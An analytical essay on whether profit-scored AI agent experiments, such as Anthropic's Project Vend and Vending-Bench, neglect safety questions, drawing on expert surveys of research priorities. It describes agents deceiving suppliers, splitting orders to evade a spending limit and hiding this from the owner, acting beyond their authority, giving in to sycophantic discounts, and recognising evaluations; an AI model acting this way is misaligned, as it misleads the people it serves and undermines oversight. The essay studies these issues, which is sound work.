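# Do commercial tasks steer research on autonomous AI agents away from safety questions?

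## What commercial agent experiments are, and how a task can set an agenda

In a commercial agent experiment, researchers put an AI system in charge of a business, or give it goods to buy and sell, and record how it does. Some experiments run entirely in software, with simulated money, and others take place in real shops. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how a vending machine that the startup Andon Labs installed at the AI company Anthropic led within a year to AI-run stores and cafés.

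Results of both kinds usually reach the public as an amount of money earned or lost. Safety researchers tend to worry instead about whether an AI system keeps to its goal over weeks of work, deceives people, or gathers money or access that nobody told it to gather. Commercial tasks might draw research away from these concerns or might be a good way to study them.

### Agents, shops and simulated shops

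A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act in a loop toward a goal. The program gives the model the goal and a set of tools, such as web search, email or a till. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent in roughly these terms.

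The scaffold is the software around the model. Engineers also call it a "harness". Anthropic's engineering guide to agent evaluations treats the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) responds to widespread confusion over them. The scaffold supplies the model's tools and memory. Memory matters on long jobs because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In most of Backlund and Petersson's runs, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own history and had to keep notes on anything older. The system prompt contains the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts. For Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial of an AI-run office shop, the experimenters wrote in the system prompt that the model owned a vending machine and that its task was "to generate profits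 from it".

In a field experiment, the agent deals with real people, money or websites. In a business simulation, software plays everyone else. The large advantage of a simulation is that researchers can rerun it. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and got very different results from run to run, which a single real shop would not have shown. But a real shop has customers who improvise, some of whom try to cheat the agent. An experiment can also mix the two. Project Vend had real customers, but its email tool could not send real mail, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

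The design of a simulation also determines whom the agent could wrong. In Vending-Bench, a second language model writes the suppliers' emails, so the agent can at least try to bluff a supplier. It can't lie to customers, because they are simulated by a formula that lowers sales as the price rises.

### Five choices in framing a task

Anyone who designs such an experiment makes at least five choices, which together form the task framing.

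- The setting is the world the agent works in and who else is in it. A shop comes with customers, suppliers and an owner.
- The instruction is what the experimenter asks the agent to do, and it need not match what the experimenter hopes to learn. Andon Labs told the agent at its Stockholm café to run the place at a profit, be friendly and work out the details, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. A staff member gave the purpose as seeing what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people.
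- The headline score is the single number by which a study ranks agents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, survey the recent benchmarks in which an agent runs a business and find that they judge it mainly by its accumulated economic outcome. Their own score is net assets at the end: cash plus unexpired stock, valued at cost.
- What observers record depends on the categories they bring to the logs. For Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, the company looked for "capabilities" and "misbehavior". The second heading includes deception, power-seeking and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success).
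- The fixes are what the team repairs afterward, and so what it studies next. After the first Project Vend trial, Anthropic proposed stronger prompts, better search and software for tracking customers.

These five need not match. For example, a team could run a shop, instruct the agent to make money, and rank models by how often they told the truth. Journalists then choose what to emphasize. Andon Labs opened its café to raise ethical questions, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) began by reporting fewer than ten purchases on most days and computing costs that often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

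### One week in an invented shop

Suppose an agent runs a kiosk in an office building. The owner has given it $1,000, told it to make a profit, and forbidden any order above $200 without approval.

On Monday the agent buys $180 of snacks and drinks. On Tuesday a customer asks whether the granola bars are free of nuts. The agent has no ingredient list, but it answers yes and makes the sale. On Wednesday a supplier quotes $400 for 20 pairs of headphones. The agent makes up a claim that a competitor charges 10 percent less, and the supplier lowers the price to $360. The agent then splits the purchase into two $180 orders, noting in its reasoning that neither will need approval. On Thursday it gives a complaining customer $20 off. By Friday it has taken in $500 for the headphones and $280 for the snacks and drinks, paid $40 in rent, and sent the owner a cheerful summary that leaves out the split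 order.

| Event in the logs | Report scored on profit | Report scored on honesty and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Invented competitor | Good negotiation, $40 saved | Deception of a supplier |
| Split order | Fast purchase of a best-seller | Evasion of the spending limit |
| Answer about nuts | One more sale | Unfounded safety claim, perhaps an error |
| $20 discount | The week's main weakness | Nothing to report |
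| Summary to the owner | Nothing to report | Omission that hides the evasion |
| Headline | $200 profit | Three breaches and one doubtful case |

Both reports are accurate. A second agent might make the same trades but ask for approval and invent no competitor. It would pay $400 for the headphones and finish with $160, or with $60 if the owner refused the order. A profit ranking would put the first agent ahead by at least the $40 it gained by lying.

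The two reports also lead to different fixes. A team that reads the profit report writes a firmer rule about discounts, while a team that reads the other report applies the spending limit to daily totals and then checks whether the agent looks for another loophole. After a year, the two teams have learned quite different things about the same model.

Researchers may report profit more often than honesty simply because it is easier to measure, whatever they care about. Anthropic's evaluation guide separates the transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the final state of the world). In its example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database may hold no reservation. Profit can be measured from the outcome. Scoring honesty requires comparing the transcript with the facts, and often judging why the agent wrote what it did, because deception means causing a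 false belief in order to gain by it, which excludes honest mistakes. Andon Labs found it hard to distinguish deception from forgetfulness and from hallucination, in which a model confidently invents facts.

### Agenda-setting, in newspapers and in research

Media researchers use the term "agenda-setting" for influence over which questions people ask, as distinct from influence over their answers. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the concept in a 1972 paper on the 1968 US presidential election. They argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount and position of news about it. The issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as most important closely matched the previous month's coverage. In a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 further studies. Most of the comparisons in those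 studies give correlations of 0.5 or better between the ranking of issues in the news and their ranking by the public.

A correlation doesn't show which side influences the other. McCombs therefore also draws on experiments by Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, who showed people extensive television coverage of particular issues, such as defense or inflation. Those viewers then gave more weight to the president's handling of those issues when judging the president overall.

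Several parts of this theory apply to agent research. McCombs uses "agenda" to describe the result of countless small decisions by journalists and their supervisors, so an agenda can be set without anyone intending it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Labs' San Francisco store beyond marketing, while the company's Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, presents its work as combining safety research with real-world testing. A profit score could narrow attention under either description. McCombs also extends the theory from issues to attributes, meaning which features of a person or topic are emphasized. An agent's earnings, manners and honesty are attributes in this sense. The effect is strongest among people with a high need for orientation, who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. For newspapers, the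 correlation rises from 0.29 among people with little need for orientation to 0.68 among those with a great deal. Many officials and journalists who read about AI agents must be in the high-need group.

The comparison is weaker for the researchers themselves. Newspaper readers depend on the press for events they cannot see, but researchers with access to the logs can reexamine them with a new question in mind. Specialists also start with their own views about what matters. But the problem may be worse than the analogy suggests, because an experimenter's instruction changes what the agent does, while a newspaper mostly selects among events that would have happened anyway. Developers may then train on the score. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that researchers who optimize for their benchmark could advance the abilities it is meant to warn about.

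### Capability, propensity and the gathering of resources

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that AI evaluation has concentrated on capability, and proposes a separate mathematical treatment for propensity. In the standard model of a capability test, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$:

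$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

More ability always helps, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong, so the newer "bilogistic" model uses an interval, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, within which the propensity suits the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds test items with such intervals on a scale from −3 to +3. Willingness to give discounts is an example from shopkeeping, since a kiosk loses customers if it never gives them and loses money if it always does.

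An agent running a shop may lose money because it cannot plan or because it goes along with whatever customers ask, and the shop's balance does not separate these causes. The second failing is sycophancy, which means pleasing the person in the conversation at the expense of truth or the assigned goal, and safety researchers have reason to care about it. The balance also depends on the agent's scaffold. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it, and an agent with poor tools may have a capability but fail to show it.

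A high balance isn't evidence that an agent behaved well either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that how safely a model tends to act under pressure is largely unrelated to its general capability. This is a reason not to treat a profit ranking as a safety ranking, though the result doesn't come from shop experiments and the paper leaves financial systems to future work.

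Resource acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power, access or influence, needs a similar distinction. It is instructed when it is part of the task, as when a shopkeeping agent builds up cash, and uninstructed when the agent does it unasked, for instance by keeping copies of customers' passwords in case they prove useful. Backlund and Petersson justify Vending-Bench partly by arguing that many dangerous AI scenarios require the ability to acquire capital. Their test measures that ability under instruction, but the agent's bank balance doesn't show whether the model has a propensity to seek capital unasked.

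Andon Labs did look for uninstructed accumulation in its real machines. Its agents sought new markets and more customers, as a growing business would, but the company saw none of them collect sensitive customer data or resist being shut down. This is mildly reassuring, but it is also what one would expect when the instruction already permits most kinds of accumulation and a human still approves the final step of each purchase.

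### Two positions, and what would count for each

One position holds that commercial tasks displace safety questions. On this view, researchers score a shop-running agent on profit, so they focus on the failures that affect that score. They put their effort into pricing, stock control and customer handling, and cover goal stability, deception and uninstructed acquisition only in anecdotes, if at all.

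The other position is that commercial tasks provide conditions that safety research needs but has trouble setting up. The task itself creates a temptation to cheat, the work lasts for weeks, and other parties have interests of their own. Andon Labs argues along these lines when it says it aims to "expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm".

The defense of commercial tasks is mostly about the choice of setting, while the charge that they displace safety questions is mostly about what researchers score, record and fix, so the two conflict less than they seem to. They conflict on one point: whether choosing a shop as the setting tends to shape those other choices.

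A mismatch between the topics that alignment researchers rank highest and those that shop experiments report would be some evidence of displacement. The evidence would be stronger if the logs contained misconduct that did not change the headline result, if money and follow-up work went mainly to business failings, or if open-world experiments with other tasks kept revealing problems that shop experiments miss. Displacement in the strict sense also requires that the same people or funds would otherwise have gone to safety questions. Shi and colleagues present AutoVend as a testbed for commerce on the web, so it would be odd to count their effort as lost to safety research.

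The case for commercial tasks is stronger if profit-seeking agents deceive or collude without being told to, and if researchers then report this and follow it up. Controlled experiments would help more, especially if they changed only the pressure to earn and found that misconduct changed with it. Defenders of commercial tasks also need some evidence that the same models behave similarly outside commerce. Lying that appeared only in vending-machine simulations would be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do in a laboratory or a power company.

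## What alignment researchers say matters most

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Showing that shop experiments neglect it requires an outside account of what alignment researchers consider important. The most detailed ranking comes from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and several outside collaborators. A larger study of AI risks and an international statement of research priorities, both from 2026, cover more ground and partly conflict with the survey.

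### A ranking of research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They asked specialists how far they agreed with two statements about each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first statement, for importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, for tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a score they call "promise", which can't exceed 25. These five areas came out on top:

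| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
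| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Scheming here means pursuing hidden aims, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. The calculation for this third area is:

$$\text{promise} = 4.75 \times 4.25 = 20.19$$

Only four people rated the area's importance, so its average of 4.75 must come from three 5s and a 4. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the average would have been 4.5 and the promise score 19.13, and the area would have dropped from third place to a tie for fourth. Exact positions in this ranking therefore mean very little.

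The numbers are small because O'Brien and colleagues got usable answers from 53 of the 515 researchers they invited, and each respondent rated only the fields they had picked as their own. Many areas received three to nine ratings. Another 29 received too few to rank, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

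The broad pattern is more reliable. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and theories of deep learning are at the bottom. The nine raters of agent oversight agreed unusually strongly, as did the 16 raters of the sixth-ranked area, which covers harmful abilities that a model may hide by underperforming on tests.

Goal stability ranks much lower. The closest area, "lifelong learning and goal-directedness in LLM [large language model] agents", came 46th of the 76 ranked areas, with a promise score of 13.04. Preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers came 58th. But a low promise score can reflect low tractability rather than a lack of concern. Raters gave preventing self-copying an average importance of 4.00, the same as methods for controlling an untrusted model, which came 15th. The difference in rank comes entirely from tractability,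 where preventing self-copying scored 2.75 and control methods scored 4.25.

Nearly all the areas describe a property or a method without specifying a setting. A researcher could test for deception in a shop, or build a monitor for an agent that runs one, and the work would belong to the third or fourth area. The survey supports the complaint that commercial tasks steer research away from safety only to the extent that people who run shop experiments fail to measure such things.

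### Risks by severity, and a joint agenda

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question the same experts several times and show them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. A team from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a lab that studies the economics of computing, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. Experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

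Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* lists dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure among developers and states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the five risks with the highest expected severity. Misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals, is not among them. On average, the panel put the probability that misalignment would lead to catastrophe at about 17 percent without new measures and 9 percent with them. Those are still large numbers, though some members thought the risk implausible with current kinds of AI, and others thought it unlikely but rapidly catastrophic if it happened.

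The risk at the top of the panel's list, "dangerous capabilities", is defined to include deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation, so the ranking does not show that the panel cares little about deception. The definition of misalignment covers systems that use such abilities to seek power or other ends of their own. The study therefore separates capability from propensity, and deception falls under both. The team did not ask how tractable each risk is, so its results cannot be compared directly with the promise scores.

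Laboratories and government institutes have their own research agendas, and the Singapore Consensus is the closest to a joint one. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined existing agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute with academic reviews. The newest edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from the same three companies, from Alibaba and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

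Bengio and colleagues single out some topics that recent events have made more pressing, though they don't rank topics. One is evaluation awareness, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. They also want researchers to track the abilities that could let AI systems escape human control, including evading oversight and "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources". They want to know whether systems have these abilities, how often they use them, and why.

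### Disagreement over multi-agent systems and reliability

The lists differ most clearly on interactions among many agents. Areas of multi-agent research ranked 7th, 8th, 11th, 17th and 18th in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. In the Delphi study, multi-agent risks made neither the top five by severity nor the top five in a separate question about experts' greatest concerns. Bengio and colleagues fall somewhere in between, since they include multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents and describe multi-agent safety as an area of ongoing research where practice is less mature.

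Part of the gap must come from the survey's questions. Ten million dollars may achieve a lot in a young field, which makes the field more tractable without making it any more dangerous. The five to seven people who rated each multi-agent area had also chosen that field as their own. Still, a market is an obvious place to watch agents compete and collude, and if the survey's findings on multi-agent research are right, that is one of the better arguments for commercial experiments in which agents trade.

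Ordinary reliability, meaning whether an agent does its job consistently, divides the lists in a different way. The Delphi category for systems that fail to perform reliably did not reach the top five on either measure, although nearly half of the panel claimed expertise in it. O'Brien and colleagues put "reliability" in their title, but a kiosk that loses money is nowhere near their threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion. (The conference abstract of *Expert Survey* has "safety" in place of "reliability" for the same 105 areas, so the label is fairly elastic.)

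Bengio and colleagues rate reliability much higher. They describe doubts about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adopting agents, and they want benchmarks that better predict agents' reliability in real work. By that standard, an experiment showing that an agent can't keep its shelves stocked is safety research of a kind that laboratories and institutes are asking for. Part of the reasoning is commercial, since they say progress on reliability and security enables innovation as much as it protects anyone. But unreliable agents also do serious damage. Bengio and colleagues cite one that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

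Findings from a shop can be hard to sort into "business" and "safety". It is more useful to separate failures that would matter only to the shop's owner from those that would matter whatever the agent was doing. The Delphi panel considered accommodation and food services among the sectors least vulnerable to AI risks, and information, national security and finance among the most vulnerable. But the sector may matter little in a café experiment, because the café is a stand-in for other settings. The experiment's value depends on whether observers record behavior that could carry over to a bank.

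### Five properties and their signs

These lists support five properties, some more strongly than others. Deception has the most support, since it appears near the top of the survey, in the Delphi panel's most severe risk and in the Singapore Consensus. Evaluation awareness has the next most. Uninstructed resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown are included mainly because of the concern about loss of control. Goal stability has the least support, since it ranked 46th, but goals that conflict with human ones are central to what the Delphi team calls misalignment, and an agent's goals have plenty of time to drift during a job that lasts for months.

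| Property | What an observer would have to record | Ordinary failure that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stability | The original goal, every later instruction, and the agent's choices at regular intervals | Poor work toward an unchanged goal, or a sensible change of plan |
| Deception | What the agent told whom, what its own records showed at the time, and what it stood to gain | Outdated stock data, forgetfulness or hallucination |
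| Uninstructed resource acquisition | Each new account, permission, dataset or computer, who authorized it, and what the agent did with it | Overstocking, or a subscription bought by mistake |
| Resistance to correction or shutdown | When the order reached the agent, and everything it did afterward | An unread message, or deliveries already under way |
| Evaluation awareness | Remarks that the situation may be a test, and behavior in matched runs with fewer clues | Normal suspicion of fraud, or confusion about what is real |

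**Goal stability** is difficult to observe because, as Bengio and colleagues admit, scientists largely don't know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any. Researchers have to infer goals from behavior. Suppose the kiosk agent described earlier starts giving away most of its snacks in its sixth week. It may still be pursuing a profit and using free samples to attract customers, in which case its notes should show that reasoning. Or the instruction to make a profit may have dropped out of its limited memory. A reminder would then restore the old behavior, and the remedy would be better software. It would be more worrying if the agent read the reminder and kept giving away snacks. A shop's accounts can't measure goal drift directly, but some safety experiments set in simulated trading do.

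For **deception**, Bengio and colleagues distinguish dishonesty, where a system says something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, where it never formed an accurate belief. An observer of a shop usually can't inspect a model's internal states, but can check whether the agent had the correct fact in front of it when it spoke. By that standard, the kiosk agent's answer about nuts may count as a guess, but its invention of a competitor does not.

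With enough cases, the direction of an agent's errors also helps show whether it is merely making mistakes. If it is, its misstatements should hurt it about as often as they help it, unless something else, such as sycophancy, pushes them one way. For example, an agent that promises refunds to calm angry customers and then forgets to pay them will save money without having planned to.

**Uninstructed resource acquisition** is hard to detect in an agent that runs a shop, because the owner has asked it to earn money. Bengio and colleagues cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can act with a high degree of autonomy, even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. To catch a shop's agent doing something similar, an observer has to check its spending for payments that the job didn't require, such as for server time. Security specialists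 also consider agents' permissions important. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and convened leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked frameworks for managing what agents may do third in importance among all priorities.

**Resistance to shutdown** can be observed only if somebody orders a shutdown. If a simulation ends on a preset day, its logs contain no evidence of whether the agent would resist. Smaller corrections are more common, such as an owner telling an agent to raise a price or stop a discount. An agent that agrees but returns to its old habit two days later may have forgotten the instruction, which an observer can check by repeating the episode with the instruction always in view. An agent that openly disagrees but then obeys shouldn't count as resisting, since a good shop manager does the same.

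**Evaluation awareness** affects how much an observer can trust the other four records, though it isn't misconduct itself. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded the evaluations could not give reliable evidence of its alignment. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it in the log, so comparison runs with fewer clues are necessary. In a real shop, an agent could instead mistake customers for simulations and might treat them worse.

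Bengio and colleagues recommend that evaluators document the environment, the task specification, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link their observations to a safety risk. The assumptions are probably the most useful of these for commercial experiments. For example, a report that an agent split an order to avoid a spending limit is more useful if the researchers also explain why they do or don't expect the same agent to evade limits elsewhere.

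### Who asks, and who answers

Employers, funders and recruitment could all shape lists like these, but recruitment is the easiest to trace. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited first authors whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, so the people who rated an area had often built part of their career on it. Respondents also read in the survey's introduction that their answers would guide funders. It isn't surprising, then, that 52 of the 53 considered at least one area both important and a good use of $10 million. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether respondents had favored their own work.

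Self-interest can't explain the whole ranking, though. Three people who picked the general theory of deep learning as a field they knew gave one of its areas, the study of optimization and loss landscapes, an average importance of 2.00, which put it last. Ratings from ten others put the use of AI feedback in training 69th. Respondents could choose several fields, so these may not have been their main ones, but specialists were willing to give low ratings to topics close to their own.

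Funders influence the list through the survey's question as well as its answers. The question is whether $10 million over two years would help, which is what a foundation asks before making a grant, and it disadvantages problems that need a decade or government action. O'Brien and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had already given $25 million for benchmarks of agents on consequential real-world tasks. It was also soliciting proposals under a $40 million program whose topics included whether models can hide dangerous behavior. That the same funder supported both kinds of work counts against the assumption that realistic tasks crowd out research on deception. Its funding priorities also matched expert opinion, but the survey can't show which followed the other. Research on industry funding comes closer to answering that.

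Of the Delphi panelists who named an employer, only 4 percent worked for a frontier AI company, and nearly half worked at universities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the panel included risk practitioners from financial services and other large companies. A panel with more developers might have been less concerned about competition among developers or the concentration of power. Companies and governments took part directly in negotiating the Singapore Consensus, which fits the prominence it gives to reliability, since everyone who sells or regulates agents wants them to be reliable. Both explanations are plausible, but the published results don't show whether experts' priorities reflect their employers or the expertise that led to their jobs.

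Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about their conflict of interest. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, which means attacking systems to find their weaknesses. Standards for red-teaming ranked second on their list of the most cost-effective priorities, and Irregular's researchers had helped design the interviews and workshop behind that list. They say their recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and they had independent reviewers check for signs of that influence. Andon Labs has a similar conflict when it argues that its kind of experiment exposes safety problems. The argument may still be right, but the conflict is a reason to check the company's logs and methods carefully.

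The lists also share sources. O'Brien and colleagues started from a 2024 review of alignment problems by Usman Anwar and others, which the first Singapore Consensus also drew on. The Consensus also used work by Peter Slattery, whose catalog of AI risks supplied the 24 categories for the Delphi study. Topics missing from these sources were unlikely to appear in any of the lists, and respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggested 16 research directions that the list had missed. Because of this overlap, the fact that all three name deception as a concern is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent lists would be.

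## AI-run shops in the real world

Since early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs have put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, a boutique and a café. Published accounts of these field experiments include a fair amount of misconduct, such as false statements to customers and officials, but most of it appears as anecdotes alongside the financial results. Only a safety report that Andon Labs released in August 2025 describes a systematic search for misconduct.

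### Project Vend, phase one

For about a month in the spring of 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged Claudius on Slack and immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

The system prompt told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The excerpt that Anthropic published contains no rule about honesty toward customers or suppliers. Claudius's tools suited its commercial task: web search, email, a notebook, Slack and control over prices. As its main measure, Anthropic plotted the shop's net value, which dropped most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes that it then sold for less than it had paid.

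Anthropic wrote up the results as a "performance review" and concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The review lists three strengths and five weaknesses. The last column below is this report's interpretation, not Anthropic's, of what each item mainly concerns, and a few items could reasonably be classified differently.

| Item in the review | What Claudius did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying suppliers | Quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods | Business |
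| Adapting to users | Started a pre-order service that an employee suggested | Customer handling |
| Jailbreak resistance | Refused sensitive orders and requests for harmful instructions | Safety |
| Ignoring lucrative opportunities | Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soda that sells for $15 online | Business |
| Hallucinating important details | Told customers to pay into an account it had made up | Customer handling or safety |
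| Selling at a loss | Quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost | Business |
| Suboptimal inventory management | Charged $3 for a soda that was free in the next fridge | Business |
| Getting talked into discounts | Handed out discount codes and free goods | Customer handling |

Four of the eight items concern business, two concern customer handling and one clearly concerns safety. The eighth, the made-up account, is borderline. Customers could have lost money because of it, but it wasn't deception because Claudius gained nothing by it. The clear safety item is a strength and concerns people misusing the agent. Deception, uninstructed resource acquisition and resistance to correction don't appear in the review.

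If sycophancy were classed as a safety issue, the discounts would count under safety. One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius accepted the point and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten the plan, or it may have remembered and given in anyway, and only the second would suggest a problem with its goals. Anthropic treats the return to discounts as a failure to learn from mistakes and doesn't describe trying to find out which happened.

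All of the proposed remedies were meant to improve the business, as would be expected if commercial tasks displace safety questions. Anthropic suggested better prompts and tools, and said developers might eventually use reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to encourage sound business decisions. However, Anthropic said it ran the shop to learn about AI's economic abilities, and never presented the trial as a test of honesty.

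### An identity crisis, and a warning about money

Two passages of Anthropic's article fall outside the performance review. One describes an episode that began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and red tie while delivering products. When told that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then decided that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work.

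Claudius's notes record a meeting with security at which it learned of the joke, but no such meeting took place. If Claudius had been lying to its colleagues, it would have had little reason to lie in its own notes too, so it was probably confused. Anthropic says it doesn't know what set off the episode. One possible factor is that Claudius had discovered some of the real deceptions in its setup, such as being told it was using email when it was using Slack.

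Anthropic reported all of this at length, although a profit score would have missed it. This counts against a simple version of the claim that commercial tasks steer research away from safety questions. The follow-up is less impressive because, although Anthropic called the unpredictability of models over long periods an important area for research, none of its proposed remedies addresses it directly.

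The other passage warns that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities, and that in the longer term AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". The trial didn't test whether Claudius had such a tendency. Claudius gave away tungsten cubes, so its behavior reveals little about what an agent that was better at business would do with its earnings. Anthropic said it was researching these possibilities, but its article on the second phase doesn't return to them.

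### Phase two: a manager for the shopkeeper

By December 2025, when Anthropic described phase two, Claudius had moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic now mainly reported weekly profit margins, and the weeks of losses had largely disappeared. The table sorts the main changes by their likely uses, which is again an interpretation.

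| Change | Use for profit | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-tracking software | Keeps track of customers, suppliers and orders | Little, though good records help expose false statements |
| Visible purchase costs | Prevents sales at a loss | None |
| Payment links | Let Claudius collect money before ordering | Some protection against fraud |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | Produce higher, more realistic prices | Fewer false promises to customers |
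| A second agent as CEO | Sets targets and limits discounts | Little, since the CEO ran on the same model |
| Human control of payments, kept from phase one | None | Limits the damage from errors and fraud |

Anthropic considered the required checks among the most useful changes, and they are also the best example of a commercial fix that serves safety. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates without checking them. Once it had to look them up first, it made promises it was more likely to keep. But Anthropic deliberately added no new defenses against manipulation.

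The CEO agent, named Seymour Cash, was meant to press Claudius to perform. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways fell by half. But Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved roughly 89 percent of them. The fall in discounts alone therefore overstates the improvement, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash.

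Cash and Claudius, two agents with sales targets, sometimes chatted all night and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". A safety researcher might call this goal drift, since the agents had strayed from their sales work. Anthropic discusses it as a management problem and eventually fixed it with firmer prompts.

Other incidents concerned the limits of the agents' authority. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a human named Mihir was now CEO. Anthropic presents these as examples of naïveté, which seems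 right, but an agent that hires people without permission or hands over control of a business on an unsupported claim would be a hazard in any organization.

As Anthropic's staff grew tired of tricking Claudius, the company handed it to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the setups from both phases. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts how the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock and the business went bankrupt. Anthropic fairly describes the exercise as red-teaming in an environment it did not control. The test was the part of phase two most clearly designed to find weaknesses, but it measured how well the agent resisted manipulation, not what an agent does when nobody is manipulating it.

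### Blaming the losses on helpfulness

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the losses are a finding about alignment, because a disposition that developers had trained into the model overrode an explicit instruction from the shop's owner. The same thing could happen with an agent that approves insurance claims or guards a password.

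Training in helpfulness doesn't explain all of Claudius's bad decisions. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soda, which was neither profitable nor helpful. Poor memory and missing information also mattered, which is presumably why making costs visible reduced the losses. Anthropic also didn't compare Claudius with a version of the same model that had less training in helpfulness.

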